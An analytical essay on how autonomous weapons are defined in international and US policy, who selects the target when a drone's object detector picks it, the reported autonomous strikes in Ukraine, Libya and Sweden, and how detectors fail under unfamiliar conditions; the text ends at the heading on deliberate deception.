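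Recommendation software applies no force. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for instance, labels objects in drone video for analysts, and a person must act before any strike. This requirement is a weak safeguard if the person approves every suggestion without examining it. Some UN delegations have worried that such nominal approval could keep a weapon from being defined as autonomous, and Sari considers the worry valid.

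Experts disagree about whether mines are autonomous. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French think tank IFRI calls an anti-personnel mine autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. Sari replies, in effect, that a mine typically does not compare things and merely reacts. The difference between comparing and reacting seems to be one of degree. An anti-vehicle mine that a walker cannot set off crudely separates vehicles from people, and a detector also just responds to its input. The clearer difference is that a mine stays where someone laid it, while a drone moves around to search for targets. States also have a practical reason to leave mines out of the discussion, because a separate protocol already regulates them.

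The most similar weapons are munitions that search for radar signals. The Israeli Harpy, for example, flies to a set area, circles, and compares any signal it receives with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. When it finds a match, it dives, but it aborts the attack if the radar switches off. Operators can launch it without knowing where any radar is. Sari contrasts the Harpy with a missile that a crew fires at one radar they have already found. That missile uses the radar's signal only to improve its aim.

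The Harpy's rule has the same form as a detector's rule, but uses a radio signal instead of a label and score. The signal is strong evidence because a hostile air-defence radar is a military target for what it does when it transmits. The Harpy therefore checks the relevant feature almost directly instead of using a proxy. This advantage depends on the library, because a munition that homed on any radar signal could also attack the radar of a ferry or a civilian airport.

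### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

Under the main definitions, having people write the target profile does not make a weapon less autonomous. The definitions differ in how they distinguish a weapon that selects its own target from one that attacks a target people have selected.

| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Where people chose the particular target |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | It selects and engages one or more targets without human intervention | Not autonomous, because a person did the selecting |
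| US Directive 3000.09 | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | "Semi-autonomous", if the intention is to engage only targets or specific groups that an operator selected |
| Paragraph 25 of the UN expert group's report | It is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without intervention by a human operating it | Treated differently, if the attackers determined the specific target or group |

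The directive sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. Sari, writing in August 2026, cites the January 2023 version. Sayler's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that the American definition of these systems depends on the operator's role, while some other countries have reserved the term for weapons with human-level cognition. By that standard, no weapon with a small object detector would count, even if it spent hours looking for trucks to attack without human supervision.

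Paragraph 25 comes from the group of governmental experts that discusses these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates at a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

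Shortly before the adoption, he put on record the group's understanding that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them in the paragraph, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session. Under this reading, neither the purpose the system was designed for nor its primary function matters, and the group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms.

He then explained that a system still counts as autonomous if people name a category or class of target and the system determines which objects within it to attack. A "specific group of targets", by contrast, is a grouping that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined. He gave the example of a particular formation that they had identified. The word "specific" was a late addition, and Nigeria's delegate supported it in United Nations debate because it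 made the reference to predetermined targets clearer. Without it, a government could more easily have argued that "all trucks in the district" was a group its officers had chosen.

The American category of semi-autonomous weapons is based on how a weapon is intended to be used, while paragraph 25 is based on what it can do. Suppose a drone can search for trucks by itself, but its unit uses it only against vehicles that a pilot has picked. An American official could call it semi-autonomous because nobody intends it to do more. Paragraph 25 would cover the drone because of its capability, although the provision on specific targets seems to exclude each of these attacks. The chair asked delegations to read the parts of the paragraph together, which leaves some doubt about how to classify the drone while it is in storage.

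The GGE on LAWS argued for years over the verbs in its description of these weapons. In 2019 the group wrote of autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement" of a target. The word "or" could make the description cover homing missiles that armies have used for decades, while "and" could exclude a weapon if a person performs just one of the three functions. A draft of November 2024 tried "identify and/or select, and engage". The draft of May 2025 dropped "identify", on the understanding that selecting a target includes identifying it. *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, restored the word.

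The dispute was hard to settle because, as Sari shows, delegations used "identify" in at least five senses. It could mean detecting an object, confirming that it is the one the attackers intended, matching it to a profile, drawing up the profile before launch, or deciding that the object is a lawful target. An object detector detects objects and matches them to profiles. It may help with confirmation if the attackers have described their target in enough detail. It does not draw up the list of classes or decide whether a target is lawful.

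In September 2025, delegations discussed new wording from the ICRC on these functions (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The proposed wording, which Sari quotes, defined identification as scanning an environment for potential targets and matching a person or object against a pre-determined profile. This comes close to describing an object detector running a pre-set action. The December draft left out the definition but kept the point that a weapon can still be autonomous when people set the profile.

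None of this wording is final. Türkiye recorded its view that paragraph 25 is descriptive and leaves later understandings open, and in November 2026 governments gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

### The argument that people decided

Someone who thinks the definitions exaggerate the machine's part can argue as follows:

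1. The weapon attacks only what meets the rule.
2. People set every condition in the rule, and a person activated the weapon.
3. The software has no aims of its own and only compares its input with those conditions.
4. Whoever fixes the conditions for an outcome and starts the process has decided the outcome.
5. So people decided on every target that the weapon attacks.

According to Sari, the United Kingdom took a related position in 2018 on the Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects ships against missiles. The UK held that the gun can detect a target from parameters its controller specified, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning.

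The argument is right that the software has no wishes and does nothing until people activate it, but it is less convincing about what those people have set. A weapon with a detector attacks whatever the detector labels "truck", which may be a bus. People chose that label and the confidence threshold, but nobody chose the millions of numbers in the network that determine which images get the label.

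The argument also depends on the claim that fixing the conditions amounts to deciding the outcome, which is doubtful even when the software makes no errors. A teacher who promises a prize to the first pupil to finish has decided that somebody will win and how, but not that Anna will win. Philosophers call the teacher's decision *de dicto*, because it is about whoever fits a description. A decision about a particular person or thing, such as Anna herself, is *de re*. A commander who orders an attack on any truck has made a *de dicto* decision, and it doesn't follow that he chose the truck that the weapon hits.

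He is still responsible for the order. If the teacher's rule was unfair to a pupil with a broken wrist, she can't excuse herself by saying she never picked the winner. Responsibility doesn't require choosing the particular target, though people sometimes defend the claim that "the human decided" because they fear that nobody will otherwise answer for the result.

### The argument that the machine selects

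The opposing argument starts from what nobody knows at launch:

1. To select a target is to settle on a particular person or object in preference to others.
2. When the operator activates the weapon, nobody knows which object it will strike, or when and where.
3. Nobody can settle on a particular object without some way of singling it out.
4. So nobody has selected the target at activation, and no person intervenes afterwards.
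5. The system compares the objects it encounters with the profile and attacks one that matches.
6. So the system selects the target.

Sari's account of the ordinary meaning of "selecting" as choosing among alternatives by some criteria supports the opening step. The claim that the operator does not know which target the weapon will strike appears in many descriptions of these weapons, though usually with a qualification. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) says that the operator "may not know precisely" which target it will be. An operator who has limited the weapon to one field for five minutes knows a good deal about when and where it could strike.

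The argument that the machine selects the target depends on how its software compares objects, because the user's ignorance of which one will be hit is not enough to show it. A gunner who shells a trench does not know which soldier the shell will hit, and a person who lays a mine does not know who will step on it, but nobody thinks that the shell chose the soldier. When the weapon encounters a tractor, a bus and a truck, its software passes over two of them and attacks the third because of how each one looks, which a shell does not do.

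In this sense, though, a coin-sorting machine also selects the one-euro pieces. Such selection needs no intention or understanding, so the argument that a machine selects the target doesn't support the further claim that the machine is to blame.

The two arguments can both be largely right, because they are about different choices. People choose the category and the machine chooses the object. Sari reaches much the same view by looking at how armed forces pick targets when no autonomous weapon is involved. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, selection takes many steps:

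1. The alliance's governing council approves the broad sets of targets.
2. Staff find possible targets and collect information about each one.
3. They check how accurate and recent the information is.
4. They review whether each target is lawful to attack.
5. A commander ranks and approves the targets.
6. Just before the attack, the people carrying it out confirm that the object in front of them is the approved one.

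A machine could in principle do all of this, but Sari considers that unrealistic for a weapon in the field, which lacks a headquarters' computing power and access to intelligence. At the other extreme, a missile flying to set coordinates selects nothing. The disputed weapons fall between these extremes. People approve a class of target, such as "mobile rocket launchers", and the weapon then finds a particular vehicle and matches it to the class.

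The middle of the procedure matters most here, because nobody has collected a file on the particular vehicle, checked the file's information or approved an attack on that vehicle. In Sari's description, a positive match counts as both validation and approval. With an object detector, the match is a score above a threshold, so one comparison of two numbers replaces several human checks on that vehicle. NATO forces also shorten these checks to minutes when targets appear unexpectedly, but a person with authority still approves an attack on the object that someone has found.

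Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automatic even in a truly autonomous weapon. He would prefer that governments define such weapons as ones that select and engage targets, using "select" broadly to cover the whole process, and then ask which tasks people have handed over. But if selection includes choosing the category of target, and people always choose the category, then no realistic weapon selects its targets entirely without people. The definition works only if "without human intervention" refers to what happens after activation. Sari keeps the exception for specific targets and groups, which puts the boundary at the choice of the particular object, the same boundary used in the argument for machine selection.

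The choice of boundary also has legal consequences. The ICRC wants people to complete their legal assessments before activation, while Sari argues that nobody can finish verifying a target before it has been selected.

### A crate, a convoy and a district

Suppose a commander learns from port records that a single tank is travelling by sea, in a crate on the deck of a barge. A camera would show only the crate, so a rule that listed "tank" would miss it. The commander lists "crate" instead and limits the attack to a stretch of water and an hour in which no other crate should pass. The rule names a class, but the class has one member and the commander knows which. Here the commander has selected the target, and the system only has to find it. The argument that the machine selects fails at its second step, because the commander knows what the weapon will strike, even if not the exact minute.

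Both arguments look different if the assumed facts are wrong. If a fishing boat with a crate on deck strays into the area, the weapon may attack it. The system, not the commander, would have selected that boat, by matching it to the profile. If instead dockers unloaded the tank the night before, the weapon destroys exactly the crate the commander chose, and the mistake is entirely human. The label "crate" is correct in both cases, so raising the threshold would not reliably prevent either mistake.

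In another case, a commander watches nine lorries leave an ammunition depot and orders an attack on the convoy, but lets the software pick which lorry to hit. This closely resembles the chair's example of a formation that the attackers have identified, and the American directive makes a similar exception for groups that an operator selected. The exception is reasonable in cases like this, because the commander has decided that all nine lorries may be attacked and the machine's choice among them adds no new targets.

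However, the commander selected a specific group of trucks, and the detector only has a class for trucks in general. A drone that follows the convoy from the depot may be able to keep its trucks apart from other traffic, but one that arrives forty minutes later and searches the road for trucks can't. If the nine convoy trucks now share the road with three milk trucks, and the drone is equally likely to attack any of them, the chance that it hits a milk truck is 3 in 12, or 25%, even if the detector labels every vehicle correctly.

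The chair's explanation concerns what the attackers have determined, but a commander can choose a group that the weapon cannot recognise. It would make more sense to apply the exception only where the system can tell the chosen group from anything else nearby.

Finally, suppose the commander permits attacks on any truck in a district for six hours. Every step of the argument that the machine selects the target now holds. Which truck the weapon hits depends on the weapon's route, the light, and small differences in score, such as 0.91 for one truck and 0.89 for another. The weapon is autonomous under all three definitions, and the chair's remark about classes applies directly. This commander has still decided at least as much as the one who chose the convoy, and he has exposed far more vehicles to attack while knowing much less about each.

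Changing the permitted area and time can turn one of these cases into another. If the area shrinks from the district to one farmyard that the commander is watching, and the time from six hours to two minutes, "any truck" can mean only the truck parked there. As the limits widen, the rule covers vehicles that no person has looked at. The chair did not say how large a group must be to count as a class. One workable test is whether the attackers could mark every intended target on a current image before launch. They could do that for the crate and the convoy, but not for the trucks in the district.

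The test also requires agreement about what the target is. According to Outlook India, in a Russian strike in July 2026, people directed a drone to a petrol station, and the drone's software then appears to have picked out the propane tanks. People selected the target if it was the station, but the software probably did if it was the tanks.

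## Reported tests and strikes

The petrol station attack is one of six cases in which software reportedly chose, or may have chosen, what to attack. Outsiders can check very little about most of them.

| Case | What people set | What the software chose | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Unclear | Possibly which retreating forces to attack | A UN panel of experts |
| Ukrainian test, 2024 | Unclear | Which soldiers to attack | A Ukrainian drone maker |
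| Russia's V2U drone, since 2025 | Unclear | Possibly the target | Mainly Ukrainian military intelligence |
| Sweden, January 2026 | The mission, its limits and the ranking criteria | Which detected vehicle to strike | The software's developer |
| Crimea, 2026 | Unclear | The target | Ukraine's former defence minister |
| Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | The petrol station | The final aim point | Ukrainian officials and examiners |

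### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

A small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. In August, The New York Times reported that the drone had an experimental system for choosing its final target by itself. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and people who had examined wreckage, and nearly all later coverage repeats its findings.

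According to The Insider, operators had directed the drone to a specific petrol station, where the software, which had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, was to choose the target in the last stretch of the flight. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone hit the wall of an apartment building on the way to the station and exploded close to people sheltering there.

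The deaths are weak evidence about classification errors. None of the accounts suggests that the detector mistook the wall, or the people beneath it, for a propane tank, and a drone with a perfect detector could have hit the same wall. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building or turned away on seeing people. But pilots also crash, and this drone was part of a campaign that showed little restraint.

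*Russia's new target* (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes that campaign, in which Ukrainian officials counted more than 200 attacks on petrol stations in June and July. In Zaporizhzhia, the acting mayor counted 54 in the 24 days to 27 July, with four people killed and 29 injured. If her count includes the strike of 6 July, as the dates suggest, one drone caused three of the four deaths. People decided to attack petrol stations, and that decision is the main moral issue in the campaign, whatever the law permits. Nobody has published how many of the 54 attacks used software to choose anything.

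### What the wreckage can show

Meduza's *NYT* explains why Ukrainian officials believe the drones were fully autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Examiners found small computers inside the drones, at least one of them unencrypted, with images of the terrain and code that reportedly showed which kinds of object the system had been trained to recognise and attack.

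The drone had no antenna, so nobody could steer it or call it back after launch. That alone does not show that it selected a target, since a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates. The terrain images helped it navigate. Only the list of object types shows that the drone was designed to recognise targets. Together, the findings are good evidence that these drones were built to find a final target without a person.

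A list of the classes a detector can label doesn't show what it had labelled by the time the drone hit the wall on 6 July. A log of detections could settle that, but the published accounts mention only terrain images and code. The Insider and Tom's Hardware both write that the drone chose its target. That may be true, but the drone may also have crashed before it detected any tanks.

It is also unclear which drone's computer the examiners read. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the newspaper's article. Meduza attributes the unencrypted computer to the drone that struck the city. Tom's Hardware refers to computers from this attack and from intact test drones, and Assodigitale's *Drone russo con Jetson Orin avrebbe scelto il bersaglio a Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reports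 only that one of the recovered computers was unencrypted. Some of the evidence about the fatal drone may therefore come from others of the same type. Inferring from those drones is reasonable, though two identical aircraft can carry different software.

The accounts also differ on what the software was meant to recognise. Assodigitale treats the propane tanks as one hypothesis among several. A Ukrainian summary, Головне в Україні's *NYT*, reports that the systems had learned to recognise various potential targets, including petrol stations themselves. The difference matters because software that recognises petrol stations could find the site by itself, instead of only picking out the tanks at a site that people have already chosen. If smoke or a wrong turn hid the intended station, such software might attack another.

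Ukrainian officials had described such drones before. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*, a Romanian report based on Ukrainska Pravda, quotes an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry on a recovered drone of the same family, also without an antenna. He gave the software a larger role, saying that the drone follows a programmed route and then searches for, identifies and attacks a target without an operator. He did not mention a specific site that people had chosen in advance.

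Ukraine is a party to the war and has an interest in how others see Russian weapons. The physical evidence partly offsets this concern, because reporters photographed the computers and the manufacturer confirmed what they were. However, the manufacturer could vouch only for the hardware. The argument about autonomy depends mostly on the code, and the public has only the Ukrainian examiners' account of it. The accounts that followed the newspaper's investigation include no Russian version of events.

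### Full or partial autonomy

Meduza and Tom's Hardware call the drone fully autonomous. Col. Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told The New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". But Assodigitale calls the case only a possible instance of autonomous target selection and stresses that the software had to find its target within an area operators had assigned.

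Part of this disagreement comes from using "autonomous" to describe both how the drone operated and how its target was chosen. After launch, the drone flew with no human control, so its operation was fully autonomous. People and software shared the choice of target, and whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether that target was the station or the tanks.

According to Meduza, armies have until now used machine vision on a large scale only for terminal guidance. With terminal guidance, the operator has looked at the target, usually within the last minute or so. In Zaporizhzhia, the people who chose the station were not looking at it when the drone arrived, so they could not know whether a bus had pulled in or people had taken shelter next door. On the evidence so far, "partly autonomous" describes the choice of target better than "fully autonomous", but it makes the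 arrangement sound safer than it was.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS and a former adviser to Ukraine's government, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting. She had earlier been cautious about such claims, insisting in GZERO's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* (early 2025) that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine. Her claim is narrower than some headlines because it covers only documented civilian deaths from Russian drones. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) similarly limits the claim to deaths that Russia inflicted, which leaves open whether other forces had killed people this way earlier.

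### The V2U

Russia's V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area before attacking. Russia has used it in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, which also mentions months of trials in which the drone chose its own targets. Russia then began test flights with the type of drone used in Zaporizhzhia, which is cheaper to lose because it is mass-produced.

Ukraine's military intelligence took apart a Russian V2U in June 2025 and found a computer capable of running an object detector. Investigators have since linked the same family of computer to three other Russian weapons, including a cruise missile. The computer is weak evidence of autonomy because it can help a weapon navigate, stay on an object that a pilot has marked, or search for something to attack. An examiner also needs the software, or at least a physical clue such as a missing antenna, to tell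 these uses apart.

It is quite plausible that V2Us have selected targets in combat, but the published reports do not identify a strike in which the software made the choice. They do not identify a target or victims, or describe what the crew had set beforehand.

### Ukraine's own trials

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukrainian forces had tested a similar, fully autonomous weapon system in occupied Crimea during the preceding months. The targets were fuel storage and military equipment, according to Tom's Hardware. Meduza reports that no deaths from these attacks have been reported.

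Fedorov's admission is credible because he had little to gain from it while Ukrainian officials were condemning the Russian drone, but it gives very little detail. He did not publicly link the trials to particular strikes, and earlier statements do not establish a link. Kyiv Independent's *Russia suffering 'one crisis after another' as Ukraine's drones hammer Crimea* reports that on 1 July, while still minister, he credited Ukraine's growing number of attacks on Crimea to a "new technological stage of the war". He said technologies had made such operations possible, but he could have meant longer range or resistance to jamming just as well as target selection. Ukraine's security service announced the same day that five drones had hit aircraft hangars at the Saky airfield, but did not indicate whether a person or a program had picked the hangars.

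In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a battlefield test two years earlier. He was speaking at a press event at the invitation of Ukraine's embassy in London. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) qualifies the claim with "if true" and says the test took place once. The headline of *Ukraine’s Drones Can Now Kill Without a Human in the Loop* (2026) presents it as an ongoing capability.

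Tom's Hardware later repeated the claim without a caveat, in a sentence that leaves it unclear whether Fedorov had confirmed it. Such repetition can make a remark by one drone seller look like an established fact. If the seller is right, software had already selected and killed people two years before the strike in Zaporizhzhia. His claim does not contradict Bondar's statement of early 2025, because it concerns a single test rather than a deployment.

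### The disputed case in Libya

The oldest of these claims predates the full-scale war in Ukraine. In March 2021, the UN's panel of experts on Libya wrote that a year earlier, drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It added that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability. Newspapers soon announced that a machine had autonomously killed people for the first time.

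The panel had claimed less than that. It mentioned remotely controlled drones and autonomous munitions together, without specifying which attacked a given convoy. It described what the Kargu-2 could do without a data link, but not how crews used it, and it did not identify anyone who died because software had selected them. STM, the manufacturer, replied that the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button. STM would probably have denied selling a weapon that kills autonomously in any case, but its denial is consistent with everything the panel documented.

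The evidence from Libya is much weaker than that from Zaporizhzhia, where examiners reported a missing antenna and a list of object types. An operator can fly the Kargu-2, so finding one in Libya does not show whether a person or the software chose its target.

### The Swedish demonstration

The division of work between people and software is clearer in the Swedish demonstration of January 2026, because the developer has described its system. BAE Systems Bofors, a weapons manufacturer, showed a low-cost loitering munition in Karlskoga. Scaleout, a company founded by researchers at Uppsala University, supplied the onboard software.

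In the exercise, people defined the mission and its limits, and one of them pressed a button to start it. The drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. A pilot stood ready to take over but did not need to. TechRadar reports that the drone stayed connected throughout, so the pilot could have intervened, which would not be possible with a jammed drone.

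Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* states that onboard logic in the demonstration selected targets according to "mission requirements and real-time environmental data". Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains that such software ranks the objects it has detected, using criteria that people can set for each mission, and pursues the highest-ranked one. If a higher-ranked object comes into view during the flight, the drone can switch to it without asking an operator.

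It is hard to establish how much the drone decided in January. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, people set the limits for engaging an armoured engineering vehicle. If only one such vehicle stood on the range and the organisers knew it, they had in effect selected the target, and the software's ranking would have confirmed their choice. If there were several, or if the software could have ranked something else higher, the drone chose the target itself.

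Scaleout's longer article may describe a different flight. It also covers a winter strike demonstration in Karlskoga, but it lists the target types as missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles, with no engineering vehicle. It describes a flight without a network connection, whereas TechRadar reports a continuous connection. Tom's Hardware treats the two as separate tests, which seems more likely, although an engineering vehicle could have stood in for another type of target.

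The label "NATO-backed", which headlines have given the drone, describes the company more than the weapon. NATO's innovation accelerator gave Scaleout 100,000 euros, and TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* explains that the company's project there dealt with reconnaissance and helping operators identify targets. BAE Systems Bofors led the work on the munition. TechRadar noted that the Bofors press release on the event does not mention the strike, and Tom's Hardware found no sign that any NATO force had ordered the weapon or used it in combat.

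The demonstration shows that a small drone can carry out every step from detection to attack on a test range, but it provides very little evidence of how reliably the drone can do so. A system that fails 95% of the time could still succeed in a single demonstration, and the accounts do not say how many attempts failed. They also do not mention any civilian vehicles on the range. If there were none, the demonstration did not test whether the detector could distinguish them from military vehicles.

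### No published thresholds or error rates

None of the published accounts of these six cases gives a confidence threshold, a misidentification rate or a count of wrong engagements. Scaleout comes closest, reporting that a drone that has lost sight of its target resumes its final approach only after a detection exceeds a confidence threshold, but it does not give the value. Its article includes figures on how accurately the drone located its targets, but not on how often it identified them correctly. Scaleout also acknowledges that heavy fog was a challenge for the detection models, without giving an error rate.

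The only identification score to appear in the press comes from Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026), which describes a screen in the Swedish demonstration that showed the vehicle's designation and a score of 89%. No other account confirms this. If it is right, the threshold for attack was presumably no higher than 0.89, but it could have been as low as 0.5 or so. Even if the score were a well-calibrated probability, acting on it would make sense only if a wrong strike were at most about eight times as bad as a missed target. That ratio is sensible on a closed range, where the worst outcome is hitting the wrong piece of scrap metal, but few people would accept it for a road with traffic.

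The examiners who read the Russian drones' unencrypted code could probably see any confidence threshold it contained. If they also recovered the trained network, they could run it on labelled images to measure its precision and recall. They may already have done so and withheld the results, since publishing them would help Russia improve the system.

Wrong engagements are harder to count, and the known cases are not a representative sample. Wreckage is easiest to study when a drone fails to explode, as some did in Zaporizhzhia. Police, rescuers and reporters go to the scene of a strike on civilians in a city, but a burnt-out tractor near the front may go unexamined. None of the six cases includes a confirmed attack on an object that a detector had mislabelled. This does not show that such errors are rare, because there is so little reporting from the places where they would be most common.

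Even a complete list of victims would not give an error rate without the number of flights. If five of the 54 attacks on petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia used autonomous drones and one of those five killed bystanders, the rate would be 20%. If all 54 used autonomous drones and only one killed bystanders, the rate would be just under 2%. The public figures are compatible with both rates.

The attackers may not know the rate either. A drone that transmits nothing sends back no pictures of its last seconds, and the strike usually destroys whatever its computer recorded. Unless another aircraft films the strike or someone on the ground reports it, the attackers cannot tell what the drone hit.

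## Errors in unfamiliar conditions

A developer chooses a confidence threshold by looking at a detector's scores on labelled test images. That threshold may not suit the images the camera later delivers. At night, from another height or in another country, the detector may produce more false detections, miss more objects, or both. Engineers call this difference between training images and images in use a distribution shift. Some shift is unavoidable. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, point out that no training set can realistically cover every situation.

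In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, researchers set the confidence threshold of YOLOv8x, a large one-stage detector, so that it would miss about 20% of the objects in driving images from clear days. At the same threshold, it missed 28 to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold brought the misses back to 20%, but the detector then drew between 43 and 117 false boxes per image, which is too many for most pre-set actions.

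Distribution shift has four main causes. Familiar objects may look different, the mix of objects may change, objects may appear that fit none of the detector's classes, and an opponent may deliberately mislead the detector. These causes often occur together, but they affect confidence scores differently.

### Darkness, dust, background and angle

Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, tested three detectors that search drone images for missing people. They chose each detector's threshold on clear images and kept it fixed, as a team in the field would have to. They digitally altered the test images to imitate nine conditions, each at three strengths. The table gives the share of the 1,097 people in one of their two image collections who were found when the conditions were at full strength.

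| Condition | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 87.9% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| Rain | 77.8% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| Glare on water | 62.9% | 64.6% | 66.6% |
| Smoke | 30.3% | 31.9% | 39.1% |
| Dust | 16.0% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The low-light images kept about 1/22 of the original light, which corresponds to a dim dusk. No detector scored a correct box above its threshold. A lower threshold would not have helped much, because mAP, which is calculated across all thresholds, also fell to almost zero. Results were similar in real darkness, where YOLOv11 found 2 of 759 people in 300 night-time drone images of cities, although the change of scene may explain some of the drop in performance.

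Such losses are hard to predict by looking at the images. Smoke and dust reduced contrast almost equally, yet YOLOv11 found nearly seven times as many people in smoke as in dust. Rain did little harm in this collection, but almost everyone was missed in rain in the other one. Vinaykumar and Kamasani had scaled the rain streaks to the size of the picture, so they were much longer relative to the people in that other collection.

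A false negative can prevent an attack or allow one, depending on the weapon's rule. If the weapon must detect a target before attacking, it does not attack a target it misses. But suppose a drone may attack a truck unless the detector also finds a person beside it. If the light is good enough to find the truck but too poor to find a person, the exception never applies, and the drone can kill someone the detector missed.

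Unfamiliar conditions affect the detection of some classes more than others. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* trained five detectors on clear daytime driving images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The largest loss was at night, when mean average precision (mAP) fell 62.9% from its daytime value. Cars were the least affected class and buses the most, though the night images contained only 57 buses.

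A change in surroundings can affect accuracy as much as a change in light. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network correctly labelled 96.8% of new images from these scenes, but only 22.8% of images from a factory site, a town and woodland.

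To find out why, Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained a network on the surroundings alone. It identified the right vehicle in 75.6% of images from the familiar scenes, where guessing would give 2.5%, but in only 6.9% of images from the new ones. Each vehicle had probably stood on its own patch of ground during the recording, so a network could learn the patch instead of the vehicle. A network that received only the vehicle reached 30.8% in the new scenes, compared with 22.8% for whole images, so the background caused errors there.

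Shaya also varied the radar's downward angle to the vehicles but kept the number of training images the same. At the angles used in training, accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%.

| Gap to the nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

As a drone flies level towards a vehicle, its viewing angle steepens and can move outside the range covered by its training images within seconds. Changes in distance can cause the same problem. *YOLOatr* (2025) reports up to 99.6% accuracy for a small detector that recognises vehicles in thermal images at up to 5,000 metres, but it treats testing at ranges unlike those in the training data as a separate and harder problem.

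### A different mix of objects

A detector's error rate can change with the mix of vehicles it encounters, even if each vehicle looks as it did in training. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of cars and 10% of tractors as military. On a main road with 95 cars for every five tractors, it wrongly flags 1.45% of this traffic. On a farm road with equal numbers of each, it wrongly flags 5.5%. This effect is in addition to the loss of precision when targets are rare.

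The network computes each score from the image, so a given picture of a tractor gets the same score on both roads. The user can't rely on a drop in scores to detect the change in traffic, and has to know what traffic to expect.

The mix of test images can also make the wrong detector look better. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of detectors for a European defence project, using 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. Only the project's partners had access to these frames, so no public model could have been trained on them. About a fifth of the frames were filmed from the air and the rest from the ground.

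Liezenga and colleagues tested each detector as released, and again after retraining it on drone images of Chinese cities. Retraining improved results on aerial frames for every type of model, but worsened them on ground-level frames. Because most frames were ground-level, the retrained models did worse overall. A buyer choosing a detector for a drone by overall score would therefore have picked the version that did worse on aerial frames.

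### Objects outside the list of classes

According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a detector can make two kinds of error when it encounters an object outside its known classes. It may ignore the object, or it may label it as a known class with a score above the threshold. The fox at the cat flap is an example of the second error.

The European test included tanks and other armoured vehicles, which are not classes in the detectors' civilian training data. Liezenga and colleagues therefore used only two classes, "person" and "vehicle". Under their conversion table for COCO labels, a tank labelled as a train or a boat still counted as a vehicle. Even so, the best detector, RT-DETR, only approached an average precision of 30%. Small or half-hidden objects and snow in some of the footage added to the difficulty. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial.

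Adding training data for only some vehicle types can create a similar problem. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network had to recognise vehicles from an angle 45° away from any in its training data, and it got 22.4% right. Shaya then added training images at the missing angle for most of the vehicle types, but not for a few. Accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, because the network assigned most of their images to the types with training images at that angle. A military developer could cause the same error by adding many overhead pictures of tanks but none of tractors. The network would recognise tanks better, but it might misclassify more tractors as tanks.

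### Deliberate deception

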